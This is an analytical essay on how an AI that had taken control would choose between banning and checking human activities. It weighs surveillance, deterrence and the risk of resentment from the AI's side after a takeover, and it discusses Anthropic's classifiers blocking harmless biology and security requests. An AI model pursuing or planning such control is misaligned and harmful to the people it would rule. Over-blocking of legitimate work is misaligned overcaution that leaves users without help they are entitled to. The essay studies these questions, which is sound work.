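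Lost output might therefore protect people only while the AI still had too few machines. In another version of Thompson's model, people do well by refusing to produce more than they need until the AI pays them in advance, but a strike wouldn't threaten an AI that didn't want the goods. Thompson suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it did them, but they would again need to have something it wanted.

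### Enforcing the ban

Let e be what the AI spends to stop one activity. If it bans the activity without checking, it spends e whether or not the activity is dangerous, and loses c if it is harmless. If it checks first, it spends k and then spends e only if it finds a danger. The ban is better than checking when

(1 − p)(c + e) < k.

The effort of enforcing a restriction adds to c. So if stopping a harmless activity took more effort than finding out that it was harmless, even an AI with no concern for freedom would check before restricting it.

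Some bans would take much more effort to enforce than others. A ban on home computers would need almost no policing once the chip factories were gone, but people can do mathematics anywhere, with a pencil or in their heads. To forbid it, the AI would have to watch everyone, recognise the mathematics and repeatedly interrupt it. It might do better to read the mathematician's notebook and step in only when something in it looked dangerous. Blanket bans are thus easier to enforce for equipment, and targeted restrictions for thought and conversation. Fear of punishment could reduce the difference by deterring people from forbidden activities, so that the AI would rarely have to intervene.

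A ban could also make people more dangerous. If each ban on a harmless activity raises the chance of a dangerous act by r, because the person now wants to get rid of the AI, then the AI loses an additional rL on average. High stakes usually make an AI more willing to forbid things, but here they make a ban less attractive. With L at 1,000,000, k at 0.5, and both c and e at zero, checking is better for the AI than banning if r is more than one in two million.

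Resentment would also limit what the AI banned when checking was impossible. An AI with c and e at zero should forbid only activities whose probability of being dangerous is greater than r, whereas it would forbid anything that carried any risk if bans caused no resentment. For example, if a choir practice has a one-in-a-billion chance of threatening the AI, but banning it has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of turning a singer into a successful saboteur, the AI is safer allowing the practice.

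### Whether repression creates enemies

Research on human governments gives some idea of how people respond to indiscriminate punishment, though most of it concerns violence rather than bans. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) cites a review that lists at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which governments provoked more rebel violence by attacking civilians collectively. The usual explanation is that victims want revenge, and that people whom the army may kill anyway lose their reason to stay out of the rebellion.

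Lyall found the opposite in Chechnya. Between 2000 and 2005, two Russian bases shelled populated settlements almost at random. One base fired at irregular times and places by doctrine, and much of the other's shelling was due to accidents or drunken soldiers. Of the 147 settlements within range, 73 were shelled at least once. Lyall matched shelled settlements with similar ones that were not shelled, and compared rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after each of 159 strikes. The shelled settlements had 24% fewer attacks relative to the others.

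The strikes killed at least 265 people, but deadlier strikes did not lead to more attacks. Lyall suggests that shelling can disrupt rebels' supplies and lead villagers to blame the rebels for endangering them. But ninety days is too short to capture grievances that last for decades, which an AI that expected to rule forever would also have to consider.

Both results could be right if the effect depends on how much force a government uses. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that moderate violence drives people to join the rebels faster than the government can kill or capture rebels. When violence passes some threshold, the rebels can't replace their losses, and civilians decide that supporting them is the greater danger. He tested this with records of 35,130 acts of government violence and 9,451 rebel attacks in Chechnya from 2000 to 2012, grouped by district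 and month. He weighted the data to make places with different amounts of government violence more comparable.

One of Zhukov's models predicts fewer than one rebel attack after a month without government operations, 18 after a month with 100 operations, and fewer than one after a month with 250. In a second model, attacks drop suddenly at 187 operations. It predicts 297 attacks just before the drop, but the worst month in the data had 64, so the height of that peak is not reliable. Months with so many operations were also rare, since the average district had 17 a month. However, when Zhukov applied the first model to four datasets that together covered 71 countries, he found a similar rise and fall in 60% to 94% of the countries, depending on the dataset.

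Studies of protest are just as mixed. *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions* (2025), a review, reports that repression is sometimes associated with more collective action, sometimes with less, and sometimes has no effect. According to *The Backlash Effect of State Coercion*, arrests and beatings during Chile's 2019 protests were associated with more protest, and rubber bullets with less. Survey data from Zimbabwe are more directly relevant to harmless people. *Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty* reports that exposure to local repression made both opposition supporters and people who supported no party more inclined to protest, even though they thought protest had become riskier.

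A secure custodian AI would probably be well past Zhukov's threshold, since it could use far more force than any government and would know much more about its opponents. Zhukov found that governments with many secret police agencies reached the threshold with much less violence. In his first model, they reached it at 5.7 standard deviations above average repression, compared with 11.5 for other governments. These governments may differ in other ways too, but the result fits his view that violence substitutes for information.

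But surveillance would also reduce k. An AI that watched people closely enough to have little to fear from their anger could also check what they were doing with little extra effort. So a low r removes one disadvantage of a ban, but doesn't by itself make a ban better than checking.

The number of angry people may matter less than who they are. Chechen rebels needed recruits, food and places to hide, so widespread support helped them a lot. A rival superintelligence might need only a few people with the right skills and equipment. A ban on advanced mathematics would anger few people, but they would include some of the people best able to help build a rival. Many more would be angry about a ban on chips, but it would also deprive them of what they needed to help.

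Resistance would be most dangerous to the AI just after a takeover, when it also had the strongest reason to use crude bans. In the discussion under his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argued that an AI that gained control gradually could hurt its own chances by killing large numbers of people early on, because this might provoke a stronger response. Sudden, harsh bans would carry the same risk. An AI in that position might still close the chip factories, but leave alone activities that posed little danger and that people would fight to keep.

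### Whether the AI would care a little

Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, which is to make an AI want what its developers intend. Christiano thought this was far too confident. He expected AIs to form their preferences in a messy way, with many possible routes to caring slightly about the civilisation that created them. He could see the chance of such concern being as low as 50%, but not 10%. He noted that people would spend more than a trillionth of their resources on all kinds of things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

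Soares narrowed the disagreement in his reply by calling it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he thought it might satisfy this preference by making an improved imitation of people, which he did not count as letting people live.

They continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Yudkowsky had listed about ten features of human history that made people kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others. He had concluded that other minds would be very unlikely to develop the same trait. Christiano argued instead that if so many separate causes contributed to human kindness, other minds would probably have their own causes of kindness.

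Christiano used "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of weak agents that already exist. Soares doubted that even people have this trait. He said he might spend $5 to give all fish what they wanted, but would rather spend it on satisfying them in a way that led to their "learning the meaning of friendship". Christiano answered that most people would try something else if they found that the creatures they were helping disliked the help. He added that respecting someone's preferences often involves "ideas like autonomy and self-determination".

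If a hobbyist wanted a home computer, Christiano's kind AI would lose something by refusing, so c would be above zero. An AI that cared about people as Soares cares about fish might prefer to turn the hobbyist into someone with better interests. Soares and Christiano were arguing mainly about whether people would survive, but their disagreement about kindness matters even more to how free the survivors would be.

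A commenter in the same discussion asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its concern to protecting weak agents would not devote another trillionth to a taste for "exercising arbitrary power over others". Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences about people that conflicted with their own, and objected only to the claim that it would not care either way. An AI that enjoyed power for its own sake would have a negative c, so it would forbid harmless things even if checking them took no effort.

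Most evidence about how minds come to care for others comes from a single species, so Christiano and Soares both have to guess how far it applies to AIs. Neither has shown whether slight care is likely, though Christiano's argument makes it hard to be confident that c would be exactly zero.

### Peaches, apples and cheap checks

An AI that cared slightly about people might still act as if it didn't care at all, just as a shopper who values peaches a hundred times as much as apples buys only peaches. Greenblatt's critic added, in a comment under the Redwood Research notes, that a long plan makes this worse because each step gives the AI another chance to abandon what it values slightly for something it values more. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that would devote a certain share of its resources to people, however rich it turned out to be. Another commenter found this absurd, arguing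 that a mind that ignored the scale of what it was giving up would be much less capable in general.

The example assumes that an apple costs about as much as a peach. If apples were less than a hundredth of the price, they would be better value even for this shopper. Leaving the Earth intact is like buying an expensive apple, because the delay might lose the AI a whole galaxy. But once the AI has decided to keep people, checking a home computer might use only a moment of a police mind's attention. So even if the critic is right about how the AI would make decisions, an AI that cares too little to save the planet could still care enough to check home computers instead of banning them.

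A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argued that caring a little is different from caring enough. An AI might pay $1 for somebody's survival, but this would not help if it was dismantling the Earth and the person needed a purpose-built habitat in space to survive. Similarly, how much an AI would have to care to leave people free depends on what it would have to give up.

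### How much care would be enough

An AI with a perfect monitor would allow a harmless activity if it valued the activity even slightly more than the resources needed to check it, minus any it saved by not enforcing a ban. If each person were assigned five police minds that together used 100 watts, monitoring eight billion people would take roughly 800 gigawatts.

The Sun gives off about 500 trillion times as much energy as the police would use. An AI that used all of the Sun's output would need about two parts in a thousand trillion of it for the police. The same share of humanity's current income would be about 21 cents a year. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive would need to value their freedom only about two-millionths as much as their survival to accept this. These figures leave out the extra land and materials that free people would use, which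 might add far more to the total.

If the police sometimes made mistakes, the AI would also have to care enough to accept the added risk. The totals in the table include both this risk and the 21 cents, again for an AI as rich as humanity. The first column gives the extra chance, over the AI's whole rule, that it would lose everything because it checked activities instead of banning them.

| Extra chance of losing everything | Least value the AI must place on people's harmless activities, per year |
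|---|---|
| None | 21 cents |
| 1 in a thousand trillion | 31 cents |
| 1 in a trillion | $100 |
| 1 in a billion | $100,000 |
| 1 in a million | $100 million |

The police account for most of the total only if the extra risk is below about one in 500 trillion. Above that, the AI's willingness to check depends mainly on how reliable its checks are. The period also matters, and Christiano did not say what period his one-in-a-billion figure covered. A chance of one in a billion every year would add up to about 63% over a billion years.

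Greenblatt thought an AI might spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive, which is $10,000 a year on the table's scale. An AI that cared that much about people's freedom would easily pay for the police, and would accept an extra risk of up to about one in ten billion. If the extra risk were one in a billion, it would ban the activities instead.

However, the AI could treat different activities differently. Suppose avoiding the extra risk is worth $100,000 a year, and all but $1 of this comes from computing. An AI that valued people's computing at $10,000 a year and everything else they did at $10,000 would ban computers and check everything else. The same small amount of care could therefore protect most of ordinary life, even if a few dangerous technologies were banned entirely.

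If an AI cared only about people's survival or comfort, c would be zero, however strongly it cared. An AI that wanted people to be comfortable might notice the hobbyist's disappointment, but it could make up for that with good food and music and keep the ban.

Even Christiano's kind of care might weaken over time, since it concerns the preferences of people who already exist. The hobbyist misses the computer because he remembers when computers were allowed. A child who grew up without them might never ask for one, and an AI that respected only people's actual wishes would then lose nothing by keeping the ban.

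## Evidence from human institutions that bear only one kind of error

Nobody can watch a custodian AI decide what to forbid, but some human institutions make similar choices. They lose a great deal if they let something dangerous through, while other people bear most of the harm when they turn away something harmless. If the argument for broad restriction is right, such institutions should sometimes exclude whole groups even when they could examine each member. They should exclude more selectively when they start to lose something by turning away harmless members.

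An army, banks, blood services and a quarantine programme have all faced this choice. Law, politics and prejudice also influenced what they did, so none of these cases is a clean experiment.

### The exclusion of Japanese Americans

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order that let military commanders exclude anyone from areas they chose. Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the defence of the West Coast, used it to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry. Congress later set up the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians to examine the decision. The commission found that the government had removed 120,000 people without reviewing them individually, and that no Japanese American or Japanese resident on the West Coast had committed a documented act of espionage or sabotage.

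According to the commission's 1982 report, *Personal Justice Denied*, none of the government's intelligence sources had recommended removing everyone. Curtis Munson, a businessman who gathered intelligence for Roosevelt, had reported in November 1941 that each naval district had 250 to 300 suspects under surveillance. A single speech in favour of Japan at a banquet could put someone on the list of suspects. Privately, the intelligence services thought only 50 or 60 suspects in each district were really dangerous. The list therefore already included, as a safety margin, about four harmless people for every dangerous one.

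Lieutenant Commander K. D. Ringle gave the navy a similar assessment in early 1942 in *Japanese Question, Report on*. He estimated that fewer than 3% of ethnic Japanese in the United States, or about 3,500 people, would act as saboteurs or agents. He wrote that the most dangerous were already in custody or belonged to groups whose members the navy or the FBI knew fairly well. Ringle wanted boards of intelligence officers and Justice Department officials to review individual cases. He warned that interning everyone would turn loyal people against the United States, use up guards and supplies, disrupt food production and probably cause sabotage and riots.

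About 127,000 people of Japanese ancestry lived on the mainland, so Ringle's estimate implies roughly 35 harmless people for each dangerous one. If the army could only remove everyone or leave everyone alone, the threshold rule would favour removal whenever missing a saboteur was more than 35 times as bad as removing a harmless person. But Ringle thought the army could check people, and a federal judge later pointed out that officials could easily have cleared tens of thousands of infants, schoolchildren, housewives, and sick or elderly people.

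Government lawyers told the Supreme Court in 1943 that the army had lacked time to separate loyal from disloyal people. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Hirabayashi v. US* (1987) describes how that explanation came about. In his original report on the removal, DeWitt denied that time was the problem. He believed no investigation could tell the two groups apart, however long it took. The War Department asked for about 55 changes to the report, including a new statement that "time was of the essence", and tried to destroy every copy of the original. A researcher found the last remaining copy in 1982.

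The government also kept Ringle's assessment from the Supreme Court. In *Confession of Error*, Neal Katyal, then acting solicitor general, acknowledged that his wartime predecessor had known about the assessment and had still argued that nobody could tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones.

In Washington, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and his assistant, John McCloy, do seem to have believed that time was short. According to the commission, they thought investigators could identify loyal people, but not quickly enough in early 1942. If so, the army should have let people return as it cleared them. By early 1943, the War Department had recognised that military necessity could not justify keeping loyal people away from the coast. But Stimson didn't recommend ending the exclusion until May 1944, and Roosevelt waited until after that year's election to act.

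Embarrassment was one reason for the delay. DeWitt's aide Karl Bendetsen said he would find it hard to justify spending $80 million on camps for Japanese Americans "merely for the purpose of releasing them again". Lifting the ban would have forced officials to admit a mistake, and they lost little by keeping it.

Prejudice explains much more of the original decision than any calculation about errors. DeWitt believed that ancestry determined loyalty, and told reporters that "a Jap is a Jap". Ringle's report lists 60,905 Italian, 26,255 German and 48,697 Japanese aliens in the eight western states. The United States was also at war with Italy and Germany, so a shortage of time should have affected all three groups. Yet the government never removed Italians and Germans en masse. The commission describes the government's treatment of German aliens as a rough attempt to judge loyalty and risk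 individually.

Prejudice also made removal look better than it was. It led officials to overestimate the danger from Japanese Americans and to care less about what those people would lose. A custodian AI could be just as indifferent to the people it restricted, but it would have no reason to deceive itself about how dangerous they were.

Still, the two errors had very different consequences for the people making the decision. After Pearl Harbor, the army had disgraced General Walter Short, its commander in Hawaii, and the commission quotes DeWitt as saying he was "not going to be a second General Short". Missing a saboteur could have ended DeWitt's career, but removing a harmless farmer would not have. Politicians risked little or nothing by saying that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

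### Why Hawaii was different

In Hawaii, the army had more to lose from false alarms. Nearly 158,000 people of Japanese ancestry lived there, more than a third of the population, and Japan had already attacked the islands. But the commission found that the authorities took fewer than 2,000 of these residents into custody during the war, just over 1%.

The new commander in Hawaii, General Delos Emmons, told Washington that he could not spare the others. More than 90% of the carpenters and nearly all the transport workers were of Japanese ancestry, and he needed them to rebuild the islands' defences. Roosevelt replied that the labour situation "should not be given any consideration whatsoever". Emmons delayed, asked for ships and troops that he knew were scarce, and eventually sent only a small number of people to the mainland.

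In his plan of October 1942, he also changed whom he proposed to send, giving priority to people who used up the islands' resources rather than to those he considered dangerous. The comparison of c with k would predict this. The army lost labour if it removed a harmless carpenter, so it had a reason to check whether he was harmless. It had no such reason to check somebody it regarded as a burden.

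Hawaii also differed from the West Coast in ways unrelated to labour. It had less racial hostility, and Emmons distrusted the rumours that DeWitt believed. Martial law also gave the army other ways to control people, including a curfew for everybody, mail censorship, monitoring of telephone calls between the islands and fingerprinting of all civilians over the age of six. Emmons could therefore watch the whole population more closely than DeWitt could, which made mass removal less useful. These differences make it hard to say how much the carpenters mattered, but Emmons certainly treated their work as a reason to keep them.

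### Banks that drop risky customers

The Bank Secrecy Act and related rules require American banks to look for money laundering, and regulators can fine banks that do too little. A bank that closes an honest customer's account usually loses the profit on that account, but the customer bears the rest of the harm.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed banks near the Mexican border. GAO's *Banking at the Border* (2018) estimates that 80% had closed accounts because of the risk of breaking these rules. Small businesses that handled a lot of cash were among the business customers they dropped most often. An estimated 80% had also limited or refused accounts for customers in high-risk groups because they drew more attention from regulators. Both estimates have a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

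The figure for limits and refusals is better evidence of broad restriction than the figure for account closures. A bank that turns away a type of customer because regulators watch that type closely may not have examined anyone. When a bank closes an account, it may have examined that customer and found something wrong, which would be targeted restriction. Neither figure measures the share of honest customers who lost their accounts.

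Checking took a lot of work in this region. GAO found that in 2016 the average branch there filed two and a half times as many suspicious activity reports as the average branch in other high-risk counties. In 2018 testimony, GAO described banks that had closed the accounts of money transmitters (firms that send customers' money abroad) because the checks the banks thought necessary to minimise the risk of fines were expensive.

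Suppose a transmitter's account earns a bank $5,000 a year before the cost of checks, and checking it properly costs $8,000 a year. The bank would lose $3,000 a year by keeping the account open, so it might close the account even if it were almost certain that the transmitter was honest. It would keep the account if the income rose above $8,000 or the cost of the checks fell below $5,000.

Banks gave similar reasons for turning away charities that work in high-risk countries. Their representatives told GAO (2021) that it was expensive to make sure nobody would use the money for illicit purposes. They also mentioned pressure from regulators and uncertainty about how much checking would satisfy them. Although banks have an interest in blaming regulation because they would benefit from lighter rules, their explanation fits the pattern, and they had little reason to turn away profitable customers.

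The fines complicate the comparison of c with k because a bank's checks can fail. Larger fines therefore give the bank a reason to check more thoroughly, which raises k. It may then close accounts it would have kept under smaller fines, even though its customers are no more dangerous and bring in just as much income.

Closing an account also doesn't stop the customer from moving money. Nine of the 12 money transmitters that GAO interviewed, including all four that served Somalia, had turned to channels outside the banking system, such as transporting cash, which raised their costs and risks. Treasury officials, though, saw no evidence that people were sending less money home or paying more to send it.

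If customers turned away by a bank move their money by suitcase, the authorities may find it harder to trace, but the bank is no longer responsible for it. A custodian AI could not pass on the danger. If a ban on home computers drove hobbyists to build them in cellars, the AI would still have to deal with whatever they built, so it would have a stronger reason than a bank to consider what people would do once refused.

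An honest money transmitter can also look for another bank or offer to pay for the extra checks. People ruled by a custodian AI would have no other ruler to turn to, and might have nothing to offer that it wanted.

### Blood from gay and bisexual men

Blood services had strong reasons to exclude gay and bisexual men when the AIDS epidemic began. An infected donation could kill the recipient, the infection was much more common among these men than in the general population, and no test for it existed. The first HIV antibody tests arrived in 1985 and were already good at telling infected blood from uninfected blood.

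Antibodies take weeks to appear, so these tests could miss a recent infection. Around 2000, blood services added tests for HIV's genetic material, which cut the time a new infection could go undetected to roughly ten days, but the rules didn't change until much later.

| Rule for men who have sex with men | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 12 months after sex with a man, instead of permanent exclusion | 2011 | 2015 |
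| Wait three months | 2017 | 2020 |
| Individual assessment | June 2021 | May 2023 |

Better tests were not enough to end permanent exclusion quickly. Britain kept it for about a decade after 2000, and the United States for about 15 years. Even the three-month wait was about nine times as long as the period in which the newer tests could miss HIV. Part of the extra time allowed for other infections, which can take longer to detect, but much of it was a safety margin.

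The British blood services also needed a better way to decide which donors were likely to be infected, so they set up a group called FAIR (For the Assessment of Individualised Risk). The FAIR steering group's *Conclusions from FAIR* (2020) combined epidemiology with behavioural science to see whether the services could stop treating men who have sex with men as a single category. It linked a higher chance of infection to new or multiple partners, anal sex, inconsistent condom use, drug use during sex, and previous syphilis or gonorrhoea. It also identified risky behaviours that people were likely to report reliably, which mattered because a questionnaire works only if people answer it truthfully.

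The risk of infection had also fallen. The group found that HIV was declining in the general population and that donors very rarely tested positive for a virus, although HIV still disproportionately affected men who have sex with men. The lower risk would have made a narrower rule safer even without better tests or questions.

Concern for the people excluded also played a part. SaBTO, the government's advisory committee on the safety of blood, considered ethics alongside test performance and models of infection risk in its *Blood, tissue and cell donor selection criteria report* (2017). LGBT+ organisations then worked with the blood services and scientists in the FAIR steering group. The men excluded by the old rule therefore had representatives among the people reviewing it, unlike the farmers on the West Coast.

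When the British rule changed on 14 June 2021, the blood service for England called the new check "a fairer and as safe a way to spot infection", in a statement reproduced in OUTinPerth's *Current Research and Policy Recommendations for MSM Blood Donor Deferrals* (2021). The ban had stayed in place for years after better tests became available, so concern about fairness probably helped to get the rule reviewed. But the blood service adopted the new rule only when it thought patients would be just as safe.

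The blood service valued harmless donations enough to pay for better checks, but it did not show that it would accept extra deaths to avoid turning harmless donors away. Most people would probably not want it to accept extra deaths for that reason. A custodian AI that cared about people's freedom to the same limited extent would look for more precise rules, but would adopt one only if it added almost no risk.

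The blood services also lose blood they need when they turn away a healthy donor, so it is hard to separate their concern for the men from their own interests.

The new rule replaces one broad category with several narrower ones based on behaviour. The UK blood services' *FAIR* (2025), a leaflet for donors, describes it as a "person-by-person" assessment, but everybody answers the same questions, and certain answers still mean that a person cannot give blood for a while. A man with one long-term male partner can now donate, while some heterosexual donors whom the old rule accepted may have to wait. The services still turn away many people whose blood is safe, though they have better reason to suspect each of them.

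### New plants in Australia

By default, Australia bars imports of any plant species that is new to the country until officials have assessed whether it is likely to become a weed. Computer engineers recommend the same fail-safe default.

The officials can assess a plant without growing it, by answering a list of questions about its biology, the climates it tolerates and whether it has become a weed elsewhere. The programme is nearly 90% accurate, according to research by Keller, Lodge and Finnoff described in *New study demonstrates economic value of invasive species screening programs* (2006). Critics had worried that such a programme would exclude many harmless, profitable species for each invasive one it correctly identified. Keller and colleagues found that the programme still brought Australia a net economic benefit, even with low estimates of the damage that invasive plants cause.

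An assessment that correctly classifies 90% of both invasive and harmless plant species can still produce many false alarms if invasive species are rare. If 20 of every 1,000 new species would become invasive, the assessment would catch 18 of them and miss two, but it would also refuse 98 harmless species, or between five and six for each invader caught. If only one species in 1,000 would become invasive, it would refuse about 111 harmless ones for each invader caught.

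Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage an invader does. The figures below compare the total losses from 1,000 species under three policies, assuming 20 are invasive. Refusing one harmless species counts as a loss of 1, and the assessments add no loss.

| Loss from admitting one invasive species | Admit everything | Assess each species | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 980 |
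| 100 | 2,000 | 298 | 980 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 2,098 | 980 |

Assessment is the best of the three policies if an invader is between about 5 and 441 times as bad as refusing a harmless plant. Above that range, Australia would do better to refuse everything, because the two invaders that the assessment missed would do more damage than all the harmless plants were worth. A custodian AI with an L/c of a million would be far above the range. It would prefer checking only if the assessment missed fewer than about one invader in 20,000, even if checking were free and never led it to refuse a harmless plant.

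*Weed risk assessment*, a critical review, argues that because so few species become weeds, assessments like Australia's are usually not accurate enough, even after allowing for the costs and benefits of each decision. It also questions how well anyone can predict a plant's behaviour in a complex ecosystem, and how far biases distort experts' judgements. The favourable result for Australia therefore depends on estimates of how many species would become invasive and how much damage they would do, which are hard to make for plants that have not yet arrived.

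The Australian programme shows that refusing everything unfamiliar need not lead to a permanent ban. Nurseries and gardeners want new plants, and the country gains from harmless ones, so somebody has a reason to finish assessing them. If nobody valued new plants, the government could save money by closing the assessment office and leaving every application unanswered.

### How the cases compare with a custodian AI

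The institutions tended to be more selective when excluding harmless members made them lose something they valued.

| Case | What the institution lost by excluding the harmless | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Army on the West Coast | Very little, in DeWitt's view | Removed everyone of Japanese ancestry |
| Army in Hawaii | Workers it needed | Detained just over 1% |
| Banks near the Mexican border | Income, sometimes less than the cost of checking | Often limited or refused high-risk customers |
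| British blood services | Healthy donors, and a reputation for fairness | Excluded a whole group, then narrowed the rule |
| Australian plant quarantine | Trade in harmless plants | Refused each new species until it had assessed it |

This pattern supports the claim that c matters, but it doesn't show how often institutions restrict people broadly, because the cases are not a random sample. Each case also has other explanations. The West Coast case is the weakest evidence that unequal errors drove the decision, since DeWitt's racial beliefs could have led him to remove everyone even if both kinds of error had been equally bad for him.

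The internment of Japanese Americans shows that good information is not enough to prevent broad restrictions. The government had Ringle's estimate, and the navy and FBI knew a good deal about the groups he considered most dangerous. DeWitt showed no interest in consulting Ringle, who twice travelled to San Francisco and failed to get a meeting with Bendetsen. A custodian AI might ignore its perfect monitor in the same way.

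Outsiders can force an institution to take account of its false alarms. In 1944 the Supreme Court let the exclusion of Japanese Americans stand, but ruled that the government could not detain citizens it admitted were loyal. Voters can replace a government that bans too much, and customers can leave a bank, or an AI company whose filters refuse too many harmless requests. These pressures often work slowly. Gordon Hirabayashi defied the curfew and exclusion orders in 1942, but it was 1987 before an appeals court ruled that both his convictions should be overturned. Nobody could put similar pressure on a custodian AI, so the record of human institutions may lead us to expect such an AI to be more selective than it would be.

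Human monitoring is also far worse than a superintelligence's would be. Banks need staff to investigate customers, blood tests miss recent infections, and botanists have to guess how a plant will behave in a new country. Much of the banks' reason for refusing whole categories of customer would not apply to an AI that could do all this quickly and almost without error. If it valued harmless activities even slightly, it might restrict people much less than these institutions do.

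An AI might also change its mind more easily. Bendetsen worried about how the public would react if the army admitted that it could have identified loyal people all along. A custodian AI would have no voters or career to worry about, so it could lift a mistaken ban without embarrassment. But it would need a reason to reconsider the ban, and the people living under the ban would have no court they could ask to review it.

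## Evidence from the safeguards on present AI models

An AI company that screens its customers' requests can make the same two kinds of mistake. It can help somebody do serious harm, or it can refuse a harmless request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately blocks many requests that it thinks are probably harmless, and it has published its reasons.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as the most capable model it had offered to the public. The company thought Fable 5 could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. A few approved organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with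 some of the safeguards removed.

When a request falls back to Opus, the user still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than a refusal would. If the weaker model provides nine-tenths of what the user wanted, the harm from a false alarm, c, is a tenth of what it would be with a refusal. By the threshold rule, the company can then justify blocking requests that are about a tenth as likely to be dangerous. A custodian AI that cared slightly about the hobbyist could do something similar by supplying a computer too weak to help build a rival.

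### What the safety margin contains

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign. It calls these requests a "safety margin". Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so Anthropic is more confident that it is blocking the harmful ones. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

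The margin also works as a buffer, because somebody who gets slightly past the classifiers will probably reach only the requests in the margin, which are very unlikely to do harm.

In July, Anthropic described four categories of cybersecurity work and how it wanted the classifiers to treat each one. "Dual use" means the same work can help an attacker or a defender.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
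|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing an organisation's defences by trying to break in | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows are legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, writing secure code | Allow, although the margin catches some |

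Anthropic doesn't consider requests in the low-risk category very worrying, but it still blocks a large share of them. It can do this while judging these requests accurately, just as an AI could ban home computers while knowing that nearly all of them are harmless.

### From June to November 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it says it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but accepted the false alarms because misuse in a field like biology could be catastrophic.

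The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average across all subjects. But most people rarely ask an AI about viruses or software exploits. If 3% of sessions were about biology and all of them triggered the safeguards, the average could still be below 5%, even though biologists could hardly use the model for their work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad. Security researchers had similar trouble. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a research team at IBM, saying the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post.

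Making Fable 5's safeguards more precise mainly required time. Anthropic estimated that waiting for this would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. By blocking nearly a whole subject, the company could let people use the model for other subjects while it worked on a better classifier.

In cybersecurity, the blocking became broader before it became narrower. In June, researchers at Amazon reported a gap in the safeguards. The US government then applied export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users from June 12 until July 1. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could already do what the gap had allowed. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported behaviour in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The missed requests were not very dangerous in themselves, but the government's response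 to them kept the product off the market. A company's L includes such responses, so it may have reason to widen its margin even when it thinks the original danger was small.

Anthropic made the biology safeguards much narrower in August. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it should block and allow, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research. The work took several weeks. In the company's tests, the new classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help many more people interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology.

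If the new classifier still caught nearly everything that Anthropic wanted to block, about 85 of every 100 fallbacks under the original classifier were for requests that the company was now willing to answer. Some of the other 15 were probably for harmless requests too.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, a count that could include justified blocks as well as false positives.

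However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company chose "a wider safety margin" because the model was more capable at cyberattacks. This seems to mean wider than the margin for Opus 5, which is less capable at cyberattacks and whose safeguards trigger less often. The threshold rule predicts this difference, since a harmful request that the safeguards miss could do more damage with a more capable model. The biology safeguards did not change after the August update.

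A company can widen its margin and still raise fewer false alarms if its detector has improved enough. In the earlier signal detection table, the sharper detector at L/c = 10,000 forbids less than half as many harmless activities as the weaker one at L/c = 1,000.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), says that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards made it possible to offer the model to everyone. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that many queries in both fields still go to less capable models, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The page gives no new false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the margin has narrowed since September.

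### Better detection and frustrated users

Anthropic had reason to narrow its safeguards both because it had become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones and because it risked losing customers by blocking the harmless ones.

Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale in Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests. This suggests that Anthropic did not reduce false alarms by letting through many more dangerous requests, as could have happened if it had simply given in to complaints and made the existing classifiers less sensitive. However, the test can't reveal small differences between very good classifiers.

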